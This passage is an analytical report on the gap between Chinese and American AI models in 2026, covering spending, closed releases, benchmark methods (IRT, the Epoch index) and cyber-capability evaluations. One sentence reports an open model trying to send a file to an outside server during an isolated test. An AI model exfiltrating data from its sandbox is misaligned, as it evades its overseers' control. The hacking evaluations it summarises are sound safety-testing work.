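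Even the large companies can't spend without limit. Tencent's free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan (about $10 billion) after payments for computing power. Its managers expect quarterly cash spending to stay near this peak through 2027 and then fall.

### Closed flagships

Kanchwala's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.8-Max, Its Most Capable AI Model Yet* reports that Alibaba had planned to release the model with open weights. Three months later, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, as it had done with Qwen3-Max in 2025.

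Safety may be part of the reason. In October the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and had added training to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Alibaba also has a commercial motive, because customers have to pay it to use a closed model, while anyone can run an open one on another company's computers.

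Not every company is moving in this direction. Tencent released Hy4's weights 16 days after the launch, and Moonshot and MiniMax promised theirs within weeks. But such a delay gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

Closed models are harder for outsiders to judge because researchers can test them only through the developer's service, and only for as long as the developer allows it. Outsiders can therefore overestimate or underestimate a developer. Alibaba's claim in July to have the world's second-best model made it look stronger than the later results justified, while ByteDance is easy to overlook.

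Estimates of spending have the same weakness. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion in 2025. The estimate covers Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud but not ByteDance. Bloomberg's report on ByteDance's plans implies that the company spent about $25 billion that year. Bloomberg Intelligence also expected Chinese spending to stay flat in 2026, but Alibaba and Tencent alone spent about $20 billion in the third quarter.

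### How Xiaomi and Meituan entered

Xiaomi, which makes phones, cars and household appliances, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Popularity there depends heavily on price. In mid-July 2026 the five most used models were all Chinese, but none came from Alibaba or Moonshot (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*).

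Brand and Lambert judged that Xiaomi's models reached the quality of Moonshot's and Z.ai's in the spring of 2026, about a year after Xiaomi released its first public model.

Gul dates the entry of Meituan, a food-delivery company, to June 2026, when it released LongCat-2.0, but Meituan had a competitive model well before that. In December 2025, its LongCat-Flash-Chat was 22 points behind the best open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, in figures that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce. With a gap that size, voters would prefer LongCat's answer about 47% of the time. The model did worse on the Intelligence Index, where it scored 49 to Kimi K2 Thinking's 66.

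Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, about as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Meituan reports that it scored 59.5 on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6 (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*). The model is free for commercial use.

Both companies could draw on people and methods from other developers. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2, joined Xiaomi's MiMo team in 2025. New entrants can also read competitors' technical reports and use their software, such as VeRL, ByteDance's free framework for reinforcement learning. LongCat-2.0 combines mixture of experts with sparse attention, which its competitors had already described in detail. It adds experts that do nothing, so the router can save computation by sending easy tokens to them. The number of active parameters therefore varies between 33 and 56 billion and averages about 48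 billion.

Computing power was harder to obtain. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese processors. Huawei and two other chipmakers confirmed that their hardware supports the model (China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026)), but this doesn't establish which chips Meituan used for training. 杨's account of the training mentions HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips, so the cluster probably consisted largely of Huawei processors.

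With so many chips, some part of the cluster is always failing. Meituan's engineers reduced the daily failure rate by more than 70% by automating recovery and letting training continue as the number of chips changed. They also checked that repeated calculations gave identical results, because a faulty chip can spoil a model without stopping the run.

Meituan's figures allow a rough estimate of what the cluster achieved:

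1. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. With 48 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. The cluster processed about a trillion tokens a day, so the run would have taken about a month at full speed.
3. That speed corresponds to about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Roughly 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do the same if each ran at 40% of its maximum.

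The 50,000 processors therefore did only as much work as a much smaller Nvidia cluster, but that was enough to produce a model close to China's best at the time.

Preparation took longer than the year between public releases. Meituan's first open model was already strong, so the company must have hired its team and found its chips before outsiders noticed. Few companies could afford to follow, and some developers, including Baichuan and 01.AI, have dropped out. Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay and is one-third owned by Alibaba, could afford it. It released Ling-1T, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in October 2025.

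## How a gap in ability is turned into months

Tests of AI models produce percentages, but people usually describe the distance between Chinese and American developers in months. Evaluators get from one to the other in five steps:

1. They choose a set of benchmarks.
2. They run Chinese and American models on them.
3. They combine each model's results into a single ability score.
4. They plot the scores against the models' release dates. The models that were the best available when they came out trace the public frontier, which climbs over time.
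5. They start from the Chinese model's point on the chart and go back horizontally to the date when the frontier stood at the same height. That distance is the lag.

The choices made at each step can change the answer by months. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the model was about two months behind or about eight, depending on who had chosen the benchmarks.

### Item response theory

A plain average of percentages makes a poor ability score, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. CAISI uses *item response theory* (IRT) instead, a statistical method that specialists in educational testing developed for exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time, from a table of passes and failures. For its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose the simplest version, which consists of one formula:

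p = σ(θ − δ)

- *p* is the probability that the model solves the task.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- δ (delta) is the task's difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the recorded passes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, so a model that has taken only hard tests does not look weak just because its scores are low.

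Under this formula, the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI rescales θ so that a difference of 400 points means tenfold odds, as in chess Elo ratings. A gap of *G* points multiplies the odds by 10^(G/400).

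### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table compares its results with those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before V4 Pro came out.

| Domain | Benchmark | Type of task | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 74% | 81% |
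| Software engineering | PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems | 74% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level questions | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition problems | 97% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | School competition problems | 96% | 96% |
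| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | School competition problems | 96% | 99% |

The fit gave 800 points to V4 Pro and 1260 to GPT-5.5, each with a margin of error of 28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time.

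The percentages in the table make the gap look smaller because a benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard tasks that neither solves. Suppose V4 Pro has a 99% chance of solving each task in one third of a benchmark, 50% in another third and 1% in the rest, for an average of 50%. If GPT-5.5 had 14 times the odds of success on every task, it would average only 69%.

To turn the points into months, CAISI looked for the date when American models reached V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. The frontier had risen by roughly 460 points since then, or more than 50 points a month. The 28-point margin of error could therefore shift the estimate by only about two weeks, much less than the choice of benchmarks could.

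### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's technical report compared V4 Pro with American models on benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. On those benchmarks, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old.

Most of the disagreement comes from three tests that DeepSeek's report left out: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on these and by seven or fewer on the other six. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are *held-out benchmarks*, whose questions are not public, so developers can't train on them. V4 Pro's weak results on those two are consistent with the suspicion that it was trained for the public tests. But its lowest score was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI lists as public, so training on public questions can't fully explain the results. V4 Pro may also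 be weaker at kinds of work that DeepSeek chose not to report.

Brand and Lambert object that these three tests influence the result too much, and they find fault with each. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest with IRT, keeps PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI's weighting supports their complaint about influence, since it counts all domains equally and all benchmarks within a domain equally. If these weights apply to the nine benchmarks V4 Pro took, the three disputed tests make up half of the total. ARC-AGI-2 alone makes up a fifth, as much as the three mathematics tests together.

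Brand and Lambert also object to the *harness*, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. CAISI gave every model the same simple harness and a fixed token budget. Developers train their models to work in more elaborate harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so tests in a simple one may miss much of what a model can do. For example, Brand and Lambert contrast benchmark results on rewriting programs in a new language with the real case of Bun, a programming tool that was rewritten in another language, with a million lines changed. They disagree about what better tests would find. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

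CAISI has good answers to some of these objections. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that the model was running properly. The simple harness also held back the American models, though nobody has shown that it did so to the same degree.

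The research group Epoch AI, whose index uses a different mix of benchmarks from CAISI's, gives V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5 150.0. This supports CAISI's figure of eight months, although the two mixes overlap. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cybersecurity. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro matched an American model five months older on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company's network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest American model of its time. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, V4 Pro still matched the model five months older, so the lower token limit probably did not cause that gap.

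Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate for V4 Pro, and DeepSeek's two months is too low. But eight months may be too high for China as a whole. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Epoch AI gives 151.0 points to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before V4 Pro.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It needs that many because, Epoch AI notes, a benchmark usually lasts only one to three years before the best models score close to 100%. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two. GPT-5 mini, for instance, scored 78% on a set of school competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a test of much harder mathematics. Many such pairs of scores show how much harder one benchmark is than another, even if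 the newest models are never tested on the older one.

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles CAISI's but has an extra term:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, measured by its ECI score. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the level at which a model should score 50%. The slope α (alpha) describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Rising from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but over a narrower range of ability.

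CAISI estimates the difficulty of each task, while Epoch uses each model's overall score on a benchmark. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about ability. The calculation produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

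These two anchors are arbitrary, so a score of 150 is meaningful only relative to other scores. Ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, though the practical value of an improvement may not be proportional to its size in points.

### Converting eight points into months

The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step before answering came out. At that rate, an eight-point gap is about seven months. But Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between the best closed and open-weight models from January to May 2026, and reported it as four months.

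The main reason is the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For every day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent day on which the frontier was "not significantly better". It tested this by *bootstrapping*:

1. Draw a new set of benchmark scores at random from the existing ones, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
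2. Calculate every model's ECI again from the new set.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the open-weight model beats the older closed one.

If the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch treats it as having caught up. A model can therefore count as caught up while the best estimate of its score is still lower. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 5% rule also shortens the lag when scores are less certain, because a weaker model then wins by chance more often.

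Companies release models at intervals, so the frontier rises in steps and can stand still for months. scaling01 describes three ways to measure a Chinese model's lag despite this. An analyst can count from the release of the next frontier model that scores above it, from the release of the last one that scores below it, or from the point where a smooth trend line reaches its score. The table applies all three to two Chinese models from April 2026, using the scores and trend that Epoch AI calculated in September.

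| Way of counting | Kimi K2.6 (151.0 points) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (149.2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| From the next frontier model above | 5.0 months | 8.5 months |
| From the last frontier model below | 6.4 months | 10.4 months |
| From the trend line | 7.6 months | 9.2 months |

Kimi K2.6 and V4 Pro came out four days apart, and their scores differ by less than two points, which is within the margin of error. Yet the first method puts V4 Pro three and a half months further behind. This is because the frontier barely moved between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, and K2.6 scored just above that plateau while V4 Pro scored just below it. The trend line reduces the difference to about a month and a half, which is why scaling01 prefers it, but it also hides real changes in how fast the frontier advances.

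### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

All the lags given so far are *backward-looking*, meaning each is the age of the American model that a Chinese model matches. A *forward-looking lag* is the time until a Chinese model matches today's best American one. It is less certain because it is a forecast.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for it, between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

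scaling01 measured the forward-looking lag from the launch of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on 7 April 2026 and which has an estimated score of 161. The trend for Chinese models is projected to reach 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months later. Uncertainty about the trend alone gives a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot's trend is steeper than the combined Chinese one and reaches 161 in late December 2026, after 8.6 months.

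If the leader and the follower each improve at a steady rate, the backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the follower's rate. Suppose the gap is eight points, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains ten. The backward-looking lag is then about seven months, and the forward-looking lag, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, is almost ten months.

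The forward-looking lag is the time a Chinese company would need to catch up if the American companies stopped advancing. Most published figures are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leaders were at the Chinese developers' current level. These figures understate the forward-looking lag if the Chinese developers improve more slowly than the leaders did.

### Sources of error

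A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on the benchmark's questions, even unintentionally, or on similar ones. This makes the model look closer to the frontier than it is in other work. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI found it only four percentage points behind the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 18 points behind on PortBench, which is private.

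Epoch AI believes that open-weight models generally do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones, and that its own estimate of the lag is therefore too short. In a March 2026 analysis, SPAR Research found that companies' own benchmark scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between Chinese and American companies. Comparing one company's own scores with another's is therefore less misleading than comparing a Chinese company's own scores with independent results for an American model.

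The way evaluators run a test also affects the scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. To measure the full ability of several American models, CAISI switched off safeguards that block dangerous requests, so its results for those models describe versions that ordinary customers can't use.

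Some estimates are based on very few tests. When the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, the way the model was hosted limited them to a small selection of tests. Their overall cybersecurity score for it came from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was larger than for other models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

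IRT can also introduce error. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual software was made for exams with many students and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, whose abilities often fall into clusters. CAISI's fit for V4 Pro, for example, used 35 models. Plain averages are no safer, since they ignore how difficult each question is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report published by CAISI's parent agency, argue that explicit statistical models make benchmark results more accurate and reliable.

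A single ability score also rests on the assumption that models differ mainly in one general ability. V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.5 in one mathematics competition but far behind it at hacking, so no single number of months describes the gap between them well.

A small percentage gap on a leaderboard need not mean a short lag in time. The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7%, under a headline saying that China had nearly closed it. But the same improvement in ability can change a score by very different amounts. Multiplying the odds of success by 14 raises a success rate of 50% to 93%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.9%. On a test that is easy for both countries' models, a lag of many months can therefore produce almost no gap in scores.

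Comparing release dates can make the American lead look shorter than it is, because developers have their models before they release them. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. The lag should be measured from the start of internal use for both American and Chinese models, so the error depends on the difference between their release delays. scaling01 expects the American delay to be longer because American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly.

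Finally, ECI scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores whenever it adds results and has also changed its method. In October 2025, Epoch described a gap of seven points as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the September 2026 data, those two models are three points apart. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.6 grew from 7.8 points in the late May 2026 data to 10.7 in the September data, although neither model had changed. That 2.9-point increase equals two and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual speed.

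## How far behind Chinese models are: the estimates

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about two to nine months behind the best American ones. They vary so much partly because they measure different things. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models from any country with closed ones. Some cover general ability and others only hacking. Several give the gap in points or per cent instead of months.

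Analysts and journalists have added to the figures from Epoch AI and the government institutes. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, tracks the percentage gap between the two countries' models, apparently on the public ranking LiveBench. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported its early summer figures, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a later figure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match particular closed ones. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates lags from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese business press, compares scores on the same index in January and December.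 In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported a forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

| Date | Source | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | ECI | 3 months on average |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index, in China Daily | Best Chinese and American models | Difference in score | 2.7% |
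| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Own assessment | 3 to 6 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Best Chinese and American models | Difference in score | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks | 6 months overall, 4 months in hacking |
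| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Simulated attack of 32 steps | Step 17 on average, against 28.5 |
| 21 August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Four tests of AI agents | 4.8 and 6 months |
| September 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Best Chinese and American models | Difference in score | About 3% |
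| 27 November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models | Forecast | Up to 9 months |
| 8 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Huxiu | MiniMax M4 and Claude Fable 5.2 | Intelligence Index | 47 points against 65 |

### General ability

Epoch AI has published average lags of three, four and seven months, all based on the same index. The seven-month average covers Chinese models, open and closed, from 2023 to the end of 2025. The two shorter ones cover open-weight models from any country.

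This difference in coverage does not fully explain the discrepancy between the estimates. By Epoch's count, the Chinese lag had never been shorter than four months since 2023. Yet in October 2025, when Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models, Epoch put open-weight models only three months behind on average. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Epoch's lenient rule for deciding that a model has caught up. Without that rule, the average for early 2026 is six months, close to the seven-month average for the preceding three years. On this measure, Chinese developers had narrowed the gap only slightly.

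Several groups assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026), and their estimates show how much the choice of tests matters. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues used none of CAISI's benchmarks but also found that it had just passed GPT-5.2. But on the Intelligence Index as it stood in June, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By the same method, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, whereas CAISI estimated eight months.

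Six months is the more credible figure for GLM-5.2, because two groups reached it with different tests. CAISI's tests also included PortBench, which is private. In October, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers in its index from 45% to 60%, according to Huxiu, and Chinese models did worse on the new version.

People in the Chinese industry tend to estimate a shorter gap than CAISI does. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 put the company's models three to six months behind the frontier. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap was two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and that it had since shrunk to two or three months.

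The SemiAnalysis study measures something slightly different from the other estimates. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and asks how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era:

1. In the era of early scaling, that model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta's Llama 3.1 passed it in July 2024, after roughly 17 months.
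2. In the era of reasoning models, it was OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it after 8.5 months.
3. In the current era of agents, it was Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three cases are few for a trend, and the third depends on the starting point. If the starting point is GPT-5.2, catching up took six months in the third era, and the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The first case is also not evidence about China, because Meta is American. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the frontier, which keeps advancing. For example, when Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7.

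Still, the study supports the view that followers now copy a new kind of model faster than they used to. Its explanation is that a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new technique, and the others then work out what it did. As a caution about its own scores, the study notes that Kimi K3 scored above Anthropic's Fable 5 on the combined benchmarks, but the analysts still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

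Estimates given as percentages make China look closest. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at an average of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, 9% in May, 6% in June and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. The fall in June followed GLM-5.2's rise to the top of a worldwide ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own. But in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, a programming benchmark, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released ten weeks earlier, scored 80%.

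The September figure of 3% has a similar weakness, because it covers only the tasks in one ranking. Chinese models had nearly caught up on those tasks, but that doesn't mean they were only a few weeks behind. In late October, Artificial Analysis tested how well models do scientific research without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and V4.1-Flash scored 13%, according to Huxiu.

For the summer of 2026, the best-supported range puts the strongest Chinese models four to six months behind the frontier in general ability. This range covers CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, both SemiAnalysis results and the estimate for Kimi K3, all of which come from outside the companies concerned.

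### Hacking ability

Hacking ability is a better guide to a model's potential for severe harm than school mathematics, because a model that can break into computer networks can do damage if someone misuses it or if it acts on its own. One of AISI's two measures of hacking ability is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 apprentices, 19 practitioners, and eight experts with at least ten years' experience.

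On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, the best models of four months earlier. It matched them on tasks at all four levels of difficulty, not just the easy ones.

The second test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model has to plan over a long period and recover from its mistakes, which the short tasks hardly require. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier.

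These results for GLM-5.2 are the two ends of AISI's range of four to seven months. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but more than seven months behind on the simulated network, which is outside the range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

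AISI's earlier tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the lower end of AISI's new range. The gap in hacking therefore narrowed by two to three months between 2025 and June 2026.

But GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American models of February, just before a sharp rise in hacking ability. AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps it had seen. It warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will make similar jumps. So although GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview could take much longer than four months.

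Kimi K3 provided a first check in July. UK AISI and CAISI found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the strongest American models:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the simulated network (32 steps) | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
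| Overall score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Not given |
| Tasks on which the model reached ExploitBench's highest level | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. Models earn credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 scored 32% even though it never reached the highest level, at which an attacker takes control of the target. The strongest American models reached that level on about half of the 41 tasks. Bad luck probably doesn't explain Kimi K3's result, because even a model with a true success rate of 7% at that level would fail all 41 tasks only about one time in twenty.

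Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed. For an attacker, the difference between partial and complete success matters more than the average score, and for a defender that one complete attack may matter most. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected systems. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

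The assessment implies that the forward-looking lag is at least about three months. In mid-July, Kimi K3's ExploitBench score of 32% was still below the 41% and 57% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which were released about three months earlier. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's first report and 24% in the joint one, but that 3-point difference is much smaller than the 25-point gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview.

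Low prices offset part of the gap. AISI calculated that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repetition helps only if the model sometimes gets past the difficult steps, but a model that succeeds one time in ten is likely to succeed at least once in dozens of attempts.

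The institutes last updated their assessment of Kimi K3 on 12 August. Moonshot, MiniMax and all the leading American companies have released stronger models since, so these results show how models compared in the summer, not in December.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

CAISI ran every test in its report on GLM-5.2, so the results can be compared across kinds of work. The table shows GLM-5.2's results beside those of Mythos Preview, the strongest American model in most of these tests.

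| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three school mathematics competitions | 96–99% | 95–100% | –3 to 2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5% | 83.0% | 8.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 65.6% | 26.3 |
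| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |

The gap is small on self-contained questions and large on long tasks. Part of this pattern may be an illusion, because both models score close to 100% in mathematics and harder problems might reveal a difference.

Comparing odds of success, as CAISI's method does, partly corrects for this. Mythos Preview's odds are about 1.2 times GLM-5.2's on the graduate-level science questions, 1.7 times on the olympiad problems and 5.6 times on PortBench, so the gap is still largest on long software tasks.

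Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models broadly match foreign ones in basic abilities and can be better in Chinese, but are weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. Most of the estimates in this section do not measure ability in Chinese. The Intelligence Index, for example, is primarily an English-language test.

By December, Chinese models had also caught up on some long tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where a model types commands into a computer, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 68% in Artificial Analysis's tests. It also beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Alibaba's published comparison. But on FrontierCode, where a model changes real open-source projects, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25%. M4 scored 33%, GLM-5.4 28% and Qwen4-Max 26%, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Opus 5.5 had scored 46%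 in late October on what appears to be the same test.

MiniMax's M4 also scored 43% on a test of scientific work at the command line, up from less than 1% for its previous model, M3. If this is the research test on which V4.1-Flash scored 13% in October, the best Chinese result more than tripled in six weeks. Developers can therefore eliminate this kind of weakness quickly by training for it, though the model may be less useful in a real laboratory than its score suggests.

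### Did the gap narrow and then widen?

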